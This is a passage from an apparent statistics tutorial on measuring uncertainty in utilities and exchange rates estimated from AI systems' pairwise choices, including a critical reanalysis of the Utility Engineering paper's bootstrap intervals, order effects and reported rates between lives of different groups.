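Both rows use the same data. The horse's utility is still uncertain in the second row, but that uncertainty is now included in the errors of the other two utilities, which are measured as differences from the horse's. Only the last column is the same under both conventions, because the difference between two utilities doesn't depend on where zero is set.

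The variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_x-\hat\mu_y)=\Sigma_{xx}+\Sigma_{yy}-2\Sigma_{xy}$$

A reader who has only the separate standard errors will probably leave out the last term. For the kayak and the storage account, leaving it out would give 0.19 under the first convention and 0.32 under the second, when the correct value is 0.23. Researchers should publish the covariance matrix, or at least the standard errors of the differences that matter. If they publish one error per outcome, they should name a reference outcome, preferably one with many comparisons, because the reference's error enters every difference.

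The choice of unit also affects the errors. The tutorial's program rescales the means to have a standard deviation of 1 after every update, so an error in one extreme outcome's estimated mean slightly changes the scale of all the others.

This problem affects the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which uses Bradley–Terry models to show how AI systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 rank people, companies and countries. It publishes a confidence interval for each person's score, but its description of the method omits how the intervals are computed. Each system compares every pair twice, once in each order. For a list of 100 people in which every comparison is close, the standard error of the difference between two people's scores would be about 35 points on the dashboard's Elo scale, so two people 50 points apart could easily be in the wrong order. Lopsided comparisons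 would make the error larger.

### Resampling answers, pairs or outcomes

The bootstrap avoids most of the algebra. Researchers draw a new dataset at random from the old one, refit the utility model, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, using the same zero and unit each time. The standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval. Both depend on what the researchers redraw.

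| What they redraw | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
| The answers to each question | Putting the same questions to the system again |
| The pairs, each with all its answers | Asking about a different set of pairs |
| The outcomes | Writing a different list of outcomes |

Resampling answers captures the fewest sources of uncertainty. It would be enough if the utility model were exactly right, but a system may choose the kayak over a horse more often than its other choices would suggest. Asking about that pair again will reproduce the discrepancy, so resampling answers can't reveal it. Resampling pairs can, because the kayak's estimate changes when that pair is left out of a resample.

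The next table shows how much this matters when each outcome appears in 36 nearly even pairs and the true standardised difference in a typical pair is 0.3 away from the model's value.

| Answers per pair | Standard error from resampling answers | Standard error from resampling pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

After 2,000 answers, bootstrapping over answers makes the difference look ten times more precise than it is. At that point, more answers barely improve the estimate, and only more pairs would help.

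Mazeika and colleagues report that going beyond 20 answers per pair has minimal impact on the utilities. This doesn't prove that the utilities are precise, because extra answers would also have little effect if quirks of individual pairs caused much of the error. They also refitted the mean utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at different temperatures and found correlations above 0.99. If the mean utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of two fits are independent, a correlation of 0.99 still allows a standard error of 0.10 for each outcome and 0.14 for a difference. Their paper illustrates the method with five outcomes whose utilities are −0.76, −0.64, −0.49, 0.31 and 0.92. If differences between these had a standard error of 0.14, the order of the lowest three would be uncertain.

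Researchers who resample answers should resample each order of the options separately. If the kayak won all ten answers when it came first and four of ten when it came second, only the second group varied. The standard error of the choice frequency is then 0.077, compared with 0.102 if the two groups are pooled.

Resampling outcomes suits a summary of the whole list, such as the average decisiveness of a system, but it makes no sense for the utility of a single outcome, such as the kayak, because about a third of the resampled lists would not include that outcome.

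### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior, a distribution that describes which utilities seemed plausible before anyone saw the answers. This gives the posterior, a joint distribution over all the utilities. Researchers usually draw several thousand sets of utilities from it. To get an interval for the difference between two utilities, they compute the difference in every set and take the middle 95%, which accounts for covariances without a separate calculation.

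When the data are informative, the posterior is close to the likelihood-based result. With 14 wins in 20 and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimated standardised difference is about 0.48 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.28. The prior pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

For the apartment that won all 20 answers, the prior has much more influence:

| Standard deviation of the prior | 95% interval for the standardised difference |
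|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 to 7.4 |

The lower ends are fairly close because the answers rule out small differences, but the upper end comes almost entirely from the prior. A finite interval can therefore make the data seem more informative than they are. An easy way to check is to fit the model again with a wider prior. A posterior also depends on the assumption that the utility model is right, so a posterior from a simple model misses quirks of individual pairs, as the answers bootstrap does. Adding a random effect for each pair, a small adjustment estimated along with the utilities, would account for these quirks.

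### Confidence sets for ranks

Many claims about AI values concern ranks, for example that an outcome is among a system's ten favourites. Ranks are harder to handle than utilities because a tiny change in an outcome's utility can move it past 20 others, or past none.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues build confidence sets for ranks from the differences. Their items are language models, which people compared by voting on pairs of replies, but the procedure works equally well for outcomes:

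1. Estimate the difference between the chosen item and every other item, with a standard error for each.
2. Simulate errors from the estimated normal distribution many times. Each time, record the largest error, measured in standard errors.
3. Take the value that this largest error exceeds only 5% of the time, and use it in place of 1.96 to build all the intervals. With a probability of about 95%, every interval then contains its true difference.
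4. Count the items that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse, meaning that the interval excludes zero.

If $B$ of $M$ items are clearly better than a given item and $W$ are clearly worse, that item's rank lies between $B+1$ and $M-W$. For example, if two of ten outcomes are clearly better than the kayak and three are clearly worse, the kayak's rank is somewhere from 3 to 7.

The sets can be wide. On mathematical prompts, Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked Qwen-Max first among ten language models, but its 95% set ran from rank 1 to rank 7, as did the sets of the models ranked second, third and fourth. Some sets were narrow, though. Grok-4 was clearly first on prompts that asked for something specific.

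A list of 500 outcomes makes this worse because the intervals must cover 499 differences at once, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to as much as 3.9. Suppose the mean utilities follow a bell curve, the system's average confidence is 90%, and every difference has the optimistic standard error of 0.07 from above. About 50 outcomes would then be too close to the middle one to separate from it, so its rank could be from about 225 to 275. Outcomes near the ends of the list have fewer close neighbours, so their ranks would be more certain if their utilities were estimated as precisely as those in the middle.

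These sets are valid for one outcome chosen in advance. A claim about the whole ranking requires intervals that cover all 124,750 pairwise differences at once, which means multiplying the standard errors by up to about 5.1.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues cite work by Mogstad and colleagues showing that bootstrapping the ranks themselves, though seemingly simpler, can produce intervals that miss the true rank too often. This happens when utilities are nearly tied. Suppose 100 outcomes have almost identical utilities, and one of them comes first in the data by luck. Every resample comes from data in which that outcome leads, so it usually ranks near the top again, and the bootstrap gives it a high rank with too narrow an interval.

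### Outcomes that always win

An outcome that is chosen in every comparison it appears in has no finite utility estimate, so the usual standard error formulas fail. As its utility rises, the log-likelihood flattens and its curvature approaches zero, which makes the standard error from the covariance matrix grow without limit. In practice, the optimiser stops at some large utility, and the reported error depends on when it stopped.

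The nonparametric bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, has the opposite problem. Every resample of a 20–0 result is also 20–0, so that pair appears to have no sampling error.

Software often avoids the infinite estimate by adjusting the data. Logtalk's *thurstone_mosteller_ranker*, a program for the equal-spread Thurstonian model, applies a fixed continuity correction. Adding half an answer to each side, for example, turns a 20–0 result into 97.6%, which gives a standardised difference of 1.98. A 200–0 result with the same correction gives 2.81. The system chose the same option every time in both cases, so the estimate mostly reflects how many questions the researchers asked.

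A one-sided limit describes this uncertainty better. If the true difference were below about 1.1, the outcome would win all 20 answers less than about 5% of the time, so we can report that the difference is probably above 1.1, with no upper limit. Better still, researchers can compare the outcome with close rivals that sometimes beat it. For the best and worst outcomes on a list, this may mean adding new outcomes.

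### Intervals of zero width

A bootstrap can also produce intervals that look precise because the refits have gone wrong. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) studied how AI systems and people choose between gambles, and some of its intervals are clear examples of this problem. It fitted a model with four parameters, each limited to between 0.01 and 1,000. One describes attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral and higher values are more risk-seeking. Another describes how decisively the system chooses between possible gains.

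For the intervals, they used a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new answers from the fitted probabilities instead of redrawing the observed ones. They generated 1,000 datasets with 20 answers per pair of gambles and refitted the model to each. These are some of the results for gambles with stated probabilities:

| Chooser | Risk parameter (95% interval) | Decisiveness for gains (95% interval) |
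|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 (1.28–1.35) | 1,000 (1,000–1,000) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 (0.81–0.96) | 832 (832–832) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 221 (221–221) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 (0.84–3.27) | 27 (4.53–303) |
| People | 0.87 (0.32–3.59) | 96 (7–379) |

The intervals are so wide that, for people, the data are compatible with both strong risk aversion and strong risk-seeking. This is unsurprising, because the model has four parameters and the study used only three gambles, each framed once as a gain and once as a loss.

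The intervals of zero width are more worrying. GPT-5.1's decisiveness is at the upper limit of 1,000, and it stayed there in the refits. The true value could be 1,000 or a million, so the interval reflects only where Ge and colleagues set the limit. The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 (832) and Claude Haiku (221) are not at a limit, yet they also stayed the same in at least 95% of refits to different simulated answers. Most likely, the optimiser started each refit at the original estimate and stopped there, because a small change to such a large number has almost no effect on the predictions.

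GPT-5.1's risk parameter has a different problem: its interval doesn't contain the estimate. The estimate of 0.87 means mild risk aversion, but the whole interval lies on the risk-seeking side. Two solutions seem to fit GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly. When Ge and colleagues used another version of the model, they got 1.33, in the middle of the interval. The original fit apparently found one solution and the bootstrap refits found the other.

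Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the model has problems with limits and that its parameters are hard to tell apart, and they advise against treating them as precise estimates. Their main finding, that reasoning models and conversational models form two distinct groups, doesn't depend on these parameters and held up in a separate bootstrap of the choice frequencies.

Thurstonian fits have the same weaknesses when software limits the means or spreads. Three checks would detect most of these problems: starting every refit from several different points, counting how many refits end at a limit, and plotting how the log-likelihood changes as one parameter is varied and the others are refitted.

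### Adaptively chosen pairs and pseudolabels

Mazeika and colleagues choose pairs based on earlier answers. This doesn't change the likelihood, because the probability of an answer doesn't depend on why the question was asked. But a repeat of the study would lead to different pairs, and neither the covariance matrix nor a bootstrap over the final list of pairs accounts for this.

Suppose the kayak loses both of its early comparisons by bad luck. The algorithm then puts it near the bottom and compares it with outcomes that are actually much worse. The kayak wins these easily, but easy wins carry little information, so the early mistake takes a long time to correct.

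Researchers can account for the adaptive choice of pairs by simulating the whole study. They treat the fitted utilities as the truth and use them to generate artificial answers. They then run the algorithm from the start, through all 17 rounds of choosing pairs and refitting, and repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of each utility's final estimates across these runs is its standard error. This takes computing time but no further questions to the AI system. The method still assumes that the utility model is right, so repeating the real study with new random starting pairs would be a useful check.

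The algorithm's optional last step creates a more serious problem. If the fitted model predicts the answer for an unqueried pair with enough confidence, the algorithm can add that prediction to the data as a "pseudolabel" and refit. With 500 outcomes, 115,785 pairs are unqueried, about 13 times the number queried.

Pseudolabels may stabilise a fit, but they contain no new information about the AI system, because they come from the utility model itself. A formula that counts them as answers will give standard errors that are too small. Suppose each outcome has 36 real pairs and 300 pseudolabelled ones, and each pseudolabelled pair counts for a tenth as much as a real one because its predicted choice is so lopsided. The reported standard error would fall by about 26% with no new answers. If the refit also treats each confident prediction as certain, it will push the means further apart than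 the real answers justify.

Researchers who use pseudolabels should regenerate them for every bootstrap refit, starting from the resampled real answers. The pseudolabels then vary across refits, as they would if the study were repeated.

### The intervals in *Utility Engineering*

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Utility Engineering*, requires authors to indicate on a checklist whether they report error bars. Mazeika and colleagues answered yes, writing that "most major analysis results use bootstrap-estimated confidence intervals". Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should also state which sources of variation the error bars cover and how they calculated them. The main text and figure captions don't specify what the bootstrap resampled or which results use it.

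What to resample depends on the result. For the difference in utility between two outcomes, resampling pairs is a reasonable minimum. But several of the headline results are correlations across AI systems, such as the 75.6% correlation between a system's MMLU score and the accuracy of its utility model, and their uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of systems. The main experiments cover 23 systems. If we treat them as independent, the standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 50% to 89%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the systems belong to the same families, such as Llama and Qwen. Resampling answers would give a much narrower interval, because every resample would contain the same 23 systems.

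## How estimates change with the wording and order of the question

Every resample is drawn from answers to the same wording of the question. If a different wording would have produced different utilities, an interval based on those resamples does not include that uncertainty.

Suppose researchers pick one wording from many that would serve equally well, and collect $n$ answers to it. The variance of their estimate has two parts:

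$$\operatorname{Var}=\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{n}$$

Only the second part shrinks as $n$ grows. With enough answers, the researchers will know almost exactly what the system chooses under one wording, but it may choose very differently under other wordings.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fits a utility model to the same kind of choice under three prompt formats. The table shows how much the estimate of one preference parameter can vary between formats, with standard errors in brackets.

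| AI system | Baseline | Compact table | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 (0.004) | 0.326 (0.003) | 0.186 (0.002) |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 (0.006) | 0.507 (0.004) | 0.598 (0.006) |

For Qwen 3 8B, the first and third estimates are about 26 standard errors apart. The three estimates have a standard deviation of 0.076, about 18 times the largest standard error in that row.

### Systems that always answer "A"

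Changing the order of the options is the simplest way to vary a question. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o has no firm preference, it often answers "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leans strongly towards "B". In their example, GPT-4o picks a car over $1,000 and picks $10,000 over the car, regardless of order. When the amount is $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders.

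They interpret this as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow "neither". They found that averaging over both orders improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of systems.

The improvement is weaker evidence for indifference than it seems. Suppose a system always answers "A" on 10% of pairs, and a utility model predicts 95% of its other choices. If researchers use only one order, the labels on the always-"A" pairs depend on which outcome happened to come first. The utility model can predict only half of those labels, so its accuracy is 90.5%. If researchers use both orders, those pairs become ties, and dropping them raises accuracy to 95%. Accuracy would rise by the same amount whether the system answered "A" because it was indifferent or for some other reason.

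The alternative is that position and preference both affect the answer. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting AI judges, adds an order effect $b$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y\pm b)}}$$

The sign is plus when $x$ comes first and minus when it comes second. If $b$ is positive, the system will usually answer "A" in both orders whenever the difference in utility is smaller than $b$. The position effect could therefore be hiding a real preference in GPT-4o between $3,000 and the car.

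In that case, averaging makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose the kayak's utility is 1 higher than the horse's:

| Order effect $b$ | Kayak chosen when first | Kayak chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% |

A model without an order term would interpret the 52% as a utility difference of 0.08 instead of 1. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents another correction method, reports the same reduction. When the model omits the order effect, a judge's fitted sensitivity to quality falls from 1 to 0.08 as that effect rises from 0 to 4. Outcomes with equal utility still split evenly after averaging, but the estimated utility differences between other outcomes change. With $b=4$, a true difference of 6 would look 34 times as large as a true difference of 1.

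The evidence is mixed on which reading is right. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that position bias is concentrated where two options are close in utility. This favours the indifference reading, because a constant push would be equally large, in utility units, for every pair. But the bias can also change with the question, and even between runs. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, a model leaned towards the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean in another. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison that day.

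Researchers can estimate $b$ together with the utilities if the design allows it. Asking about every pair in both orders is enough. But if lives in one country always came first and were compared only with lives elsewhere, no amount of data could separate a preference for that country from a preference for the first option.

### Why the binomial formula gives the wrong error

Suppose GPT-4o is asked 20 times to choose between $3,000 and a car, with each option labeled "A" in half of the prompts. If it always answers "A", it chooses each option exactly 10 times, so the true standard error of the choice frequency is zero. The binomial formula instead gives $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/20}\approx0.112$.

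The correct formula, like the bootstrap, has to treat the two orders separately. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of choosing the kayak when it comes first and second, and each order has ten answers,

$$\operatorname{SE}=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{10}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{10}}$$

The binomial formula gives the same standard error only when $p_1=p_2$, and otherwise gives one that is too large. But if the researchers had used only one order, the formula's standard error would be much too small. The car would have won or lost all 20 comparisons against the $3,000, depending on the order, and the standard error would have been zero either way.

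An estimate of a preference can be imprecise even when its standard error is zero. GPT-4o's answers show only that it switches between the money and the car at some amount from $1,000 to $10,000.

Repeating a question can also make answers look more reliable than they are. In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating an identical request changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, but swapping the order of the options changed it 8.8% of the time. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, therefore counts both orders of a pair as one observation. It also lists the pairs whose winner depends on the order, because averaging the two orders would hide them.

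### The wording checks in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested five kinds of change with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini:

- **Language:** English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** different capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors.
- **Framing:** for example, asking which option the system would "select" instead of "prefer".
- **Labels:** pairs such as Red/Blue, 1/2 and X/Y in place of A/B.
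- **Context:** long software engineering logs placed before the question.

They fitted utilities under each variation and describe the correlations between the resulting lists as high throughout. Their baseline was a list of random utilities, which is easy to beat because almost any wording will give the catastrophes among the outcomes the lowest utilities.

They also tracked seven outcomes while revealing the software context in ten steps. For GPT-4o mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they call minimal. If those slopes are per step, the steepest would change a utility by about 0.6 by the last step, which is large given that the paper's five example utilities range from −0.76 to 0.92.

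### A reworded question brings exchange rates closer to 1

A pseudonymous critic used the released code to rerun the experiments on exchange rates between lives. The original question might offer a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims from terminal illness. The reworded version also stated, for each option, that the other group would die.

| Value of one life, according to GPT-4o's choices | Original wording | Deaths stated |
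|---|---|---|
| Japan (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Atheist (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The order within each group stayed the same, but the differences shrank. One Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives under the original wording and about 1.7 with the deaths stated.

An exchange rate can change this much even when the correlations are as high as those Mazeika and colleagues report. Suppose a list of 500 utilities has a standard deviation of 1, and saving ten times as many lives raises utility by 0.5. An exchange rate falls from 6.2 to 1.7 if the utilities of all the American outcomes rise by 0.28. If there are ten such outcomes and nothing else changes, the correlation between the old and new lists is still about 0.999. With a correlation of 0.99, those ten outcomes could shift by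 a full unit, which would change the exchange rate by a factor of about 100.

So a correlation over a whole list is the wrong check for an exchange rate. Researchers should recompute the rate itself under every wording.

### Whether the two wordings ask the same question

The critic argued that GPT-4o mini may have interpreted the original question as which news it would rather hear. News that an American has been saved from malaria is partly bad, because it implies someone in the United States had malaria. A system could therefore rank it below the same news about a Nigerian without valuing American lives less.

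Mazeika replied that the question was meant to be about states of the world implied by news, relative to an assumed baseline. He wouldn't expect identical utilities when the deaths are stated, because that describes different states. He also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply to terminal illness, which kills people everywhere, and that the terminal-illness questions already imply that only one group is saved. The critic asked why stating this explicitly had then changed the rates so much.

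Mazeika's first point is reasonable, but it limits what the original rates can show. Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o is willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A trade means that one group lives and the other doesn't, so the reworded question fits that claim better than the original question does. Mazeika also said that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates, but this shows only that the answer error is small.

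### A neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between lives in each pair of the same 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, some countries scored higher than others, but on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair.

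Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely determines the answers, but this may overstate its effect. "No preference" is also the socially acceptable answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that systems may deny such preferences when asked directly. A weak tendency could therefore show up only when the format forces a choice. Still, the result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a strong preference between countries, and it fits the idea that forced choices can turn near-indifference into a ranking.

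### Reasoning before answering

In the same discussion with the critic, Mazeika wrote that letting systems reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the values measured without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that the systems have no single utility function. He said the result would be added to the paper, but the NeurIPS version doesn't include it.

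Other studies find that reasoning changes answers. Khan and colleagues asked AI systems to rate cover letters written to reflect different cultural values. Asking for reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which measures how much money AI systems would accept for an inconvenience such as a delay, found that reasoning consistently lowered the amount. Neither study measured exchange rates between lives, so both support Mazeika's remark only indirectly. Still, an exchange rate based on one-letter replies shouldn't be applied to a system that reasons before it decides.

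### Other evidence on wording

*Cash or Comfort?* found that the language of the prompt changed valuations more than any other factor it tested. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations across languages, but a ranking can stay similar while the amounts change. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated willingness to pay under three paraphrases and both orders. Some of GPT-4o's values changed noticeably, and Llama's were the least stable.

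Moral choices can change even more. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o went from a low rate of utilitarian answers to 99–100% after a rewording meant to remove problems with framing and memorisation. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 without reasoning on a choice between a wealthier area and one with public housing. Adding a survey result that favoured the wealthier area raised that area's share of answers from 14% to 48%. A survey result that favoured the public housing area lowered that area's share from 86% to 67%. The survey results add information, though, so they test more than wording.

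Some estimates are very stable. *EconEvals* (2025) measured the interest rates implied by six systems' choices under 36 versions of a prompt. Differences between systems explained 97.9% of the variance in those rates, while differences between versions explained only 0.31%. But the versions differed only in people's names, which is a much smaller change than stating who dies.

### Splitting the variance into answers, order and wording

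Suppose researchers ask about the kayak and the horse in four wordings, with ten answers in each order:

| Wording | Kayak chosen when first | Kayak chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The overall choice frequency is 65%. The variance of a single answer comes from three sources:

1. **Answers.** Within each of the eight cells, the variance of an answer is $p(1-p)$. The average is 0.175, or 0.194 after multiplying by 10/9 to correct for estimating $p$ from ten answers.
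2. **Wording.** The variance of the four averages is 0.0167. Part of this is answer noise, because each average comes from only 20 answers. Subtracting $0.194/20=0.0097$ leaves about 0.007.
3. **Order.** The kayak wins 85% of answers when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so each order is 20 points from the middle. The variance is $0.2^2=0.04$, or 0.038 after a similar correction.

Answers therefore account for about 81% of the total, order for 16% and wording for 3%. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies this kind of split to benchmark scores and treats its wording component as an upper bound, because that component can include other variation.

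The small share for wording is misleading, because the answer part shrinks with more answers and the wording part doesn't. With $W$ wordings, $N$ answers in total and both orders used equally, the order part cancels and the variance of the overall choice frequency is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{N}$$

| Design | Standard error from answers alone | Full standard error |
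|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 order, 80 answers | 4.9 points | 21.7 points |
| 1 wording, both orders, 80 answers | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| 1 wording, both orders, 2,000 answers | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 wordings, both orders, 80 answers | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 wordings, both orders, 80 answers | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Spreading 80 answers over four wordings gives a better estimate than 2,000 answers to one wording. In real data, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that wording typically explains 1–20% of the variance in how often one item beats another, so the 3% in this example is not unusually high.

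The same method works for a fitted utility model. Researchers refit the model for each wording, compute the quantity they care about, and use the variance between the results to estimate the error due to wording. This error comes from wordings that raise the estimated utilities of some outcomes relative to others.

Four wordings give only a rough estimate of the wording variance, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The interval around 65% then runs from about 44% to 86%.

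### What belongs in the interval

The calculation assumes that all the wordings measure the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, treats a paraphrase as a different instrument if it changes what is being measured. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) averages only over wordings that have the same task, content, answer format and level of reasoning. It recommends separately reporting the effects of other choices, such as temperature.

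By this standard, the interval should include variation from typing errors and synonyms, but not from adding reasoning, a neutral option or stated deaths, because each of those changes the question or how the system answers it. Averaging 0.16 and 0.60 would give a value for an American life that neither question produced. It is better to report both rates, each with its exact question and an interval based on several paraphrases. It also helps to report the share of pairs whose winner depends on the order of the options.

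## Exchange rates and their errors

An exchange rate might be the number of lives saved in the United States that have the same utility to an AI system as one life saved in Japan. It depends on the exponential of the ratio of two estimates, so a modest error in the utilities can become a very large error in the exchange rate.

### From a log curve to a rate

The outcomes in these experiments are quantities of a good, such as 600 Christians saved from terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues first estimate a mean utility for each outcome in the usual way. For each good, they then fit a curve through the utilities of its different quantities:

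$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

Here $b$ is the utility of one unit, because $\ln 1=0$, and the slope $a$ describes how strongly utility responds to quantity. Doubling the quantity always adds $0.69a$ to utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

Let $U^*$ be the utility of the reference, for example one Japanese life. Setting $U(N)=U^*$ and solving for $N$ gives the exchange rate:

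$$N=\exp\left(\frac{U^*-b}{a}\right)$$

The arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale cancel out of this formula.

Suppose one Japanese life has a utility 0.6 higher than one American life, and the slope for American lives is 0.5. The exchange rate is $\exp(0.6/0.5)=\exp(1.2)$, or 3.3 American lives per Japanese life. With the same gap of 0.6 and a slope of 0.25, the rate would be 11. So a high exchange rate can come from a strong preference between countries or from a system whose utilities change little with the number of people.

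The rate is a single number only if both goods have the same slope. If the slope is 0.5 for Japanese lives and 0.4 for American lives, with the same gap of 0.6 at one life, then one Japanese life is worth 4.5 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth 1,417, or about 14 each. Starting from one American life instead gives a rate of 3.3 American lives per Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues write that they combine "forward and backward comparisons" and that the resulting rates are reciprocal, but they don't give the formula. The geometric mean of 4.5 and 3.3 would be 3.9.

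### The 10-to-1 rate for GPT-4o

The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues also report a rate of roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Both rates are point estimates for a model from 2024. The figure captions and accompanying text give no interval or standard error for any exchange rate.

The pseudonymous critic's rerun of the original wording gave a rate of about 6.2, lower than 10 by a factor of 1.6. Some of the difference may be because the critic read answer probabilities directly instead of sampling replies. Either way, "roughly 10" shouldn't be read as ruling out 6.

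Some of the other rates also depend on extending the curves beyond the quantities in the questions. One experiment compares the wellbeing of named individuals in quality-adjusted life years, a unit equal to one year in full health. The plotted quantities run from about 0.1 to 10, so the largest ratio between them is about 100, but the axis for the exchange rates runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. A rate of 1,000 would require at least one log curve to hold at quantities that weren't in GPT-4o's questions. Error in the slope matters more the further the curve is extended.

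### An interval for a well-measured rate

Return to the example with a rate of 3.3, and suppose that the gap $d=U^*-b$ is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.10, and that the slope $a$ is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. The logarithm of the rate is $q=d/a=1.2$. The delta method gives its variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(q)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)+q^2\operatorname{Var}(a)-2q\operatorname{Cov}(d,a)}{a^2}$$

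If the covariance is zero, the variance of $q$ is $(0.01+1.44\times 0.0025)/0.25=0.0544$, so its standard error is 0.233. The 95% interval for $q$ is $1.2\pm 0.457$, or 0.743 to 1.657. Taking exponentials gives an interval of 2.1 to 5.2 for the exchange rate.

This interval extends 1.2 below the estimate of 3.3 and 1.9 above it. It is lopsided because adding 0.457 to the rate's logarithm multiplies the rate by 1.58, and subtracting 0.457 divides it by the same factor. Errors in an exchange rate are naturally multiplicative because the rate is a ratio.

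Applying the delta method to the rate itself would give a symmetric interval, 1.8 to 4.8. With a larger error, the lower end of such an interval can be negative, which makes no sense for a number of lives. Unlike the log-scale interval, it also depends on which country is the reference. Computing the same kind of interval for the number of Japanese lives per American life and then inverting it gives 2.3 to 6.1.

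The covariance can matter as much as the standard errors. If all the quantities are above one, an overestimate of the slope usually goes with an underestimate of $b$, which makes the gap too large as well. The two errors then partly cancel in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.8 between $d$ and $a$, the interval narrows to 2.6–4.3, and with a correlation of −0.8 it widens to 1.8–6.0. Readers therefore can't calculate the interval from the slope, the intercept and their standard errors alone.

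### A slope close to zero

Now suppose the slope is only 0.08, with the same standard error of 0.05. The system hardly responds to the number of lives, and the data are consistent with no response at all. The estimated rate is $\exp(7.5)$, or about 1,800, and the log-scale delta method gives an interval of 0.13 to 24 million.

That interval is wrong at both ends. It includes a rate of 1, which would require a gap of zero, yet the estimated gap is six standard errors above zero. It also stops at 24 million, although the data are consistent with a slope of zero, which would make the rate infinite. The delta method fails here because it treats $d/a$ as linear in $a$, but the ratio curves sharply when $a$ is close to zero.

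Fieller's method avoids dividing by the slope. If $q$ is the true log rate, then the true value of $d-qa$ is zero. For each candidate $q$, researchers check whether the estimated value is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and keep the candidates that pass:

$$(d-qa)^2\le 1.96^2\left[\operatorname{Var}(d)-2q\operatorname{Cov}(d,a)+q^2\operatorname{Var}(a)\right]$$

For a rate of one million, $q=13.8$ and the estimate of $d-qa$ is $0.6-1.105=-0.505$, with a standard error of 0.70. The estimate is less than one standard error from zero, so the rate stays in the confidence set. A rate of 1 fails the test by a wide margin. As $q$ grows, the test approaches a test of whether the slope is zero. Because the slope is only 1.6 standard errors above zero, no rate is too high to pass.

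The solution consists of all rates above about 21 and all rates below $5\times 10^{-15}$. The tiny rates correspond to a negative slope, where saving more people makes an outcome worse. Researchers who assume that saving more lives can't be worse can drop them and report that the rate is at least about 21, with no upper limit. This is more informative than the delta interval because it establishes a clear preference for Japanese lives and shows that the size of the exchange rate is unknown. If the gap were also indistinguishable from zero, the method might not rule out any rate.

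### What the willingness-to-pay literature recommends

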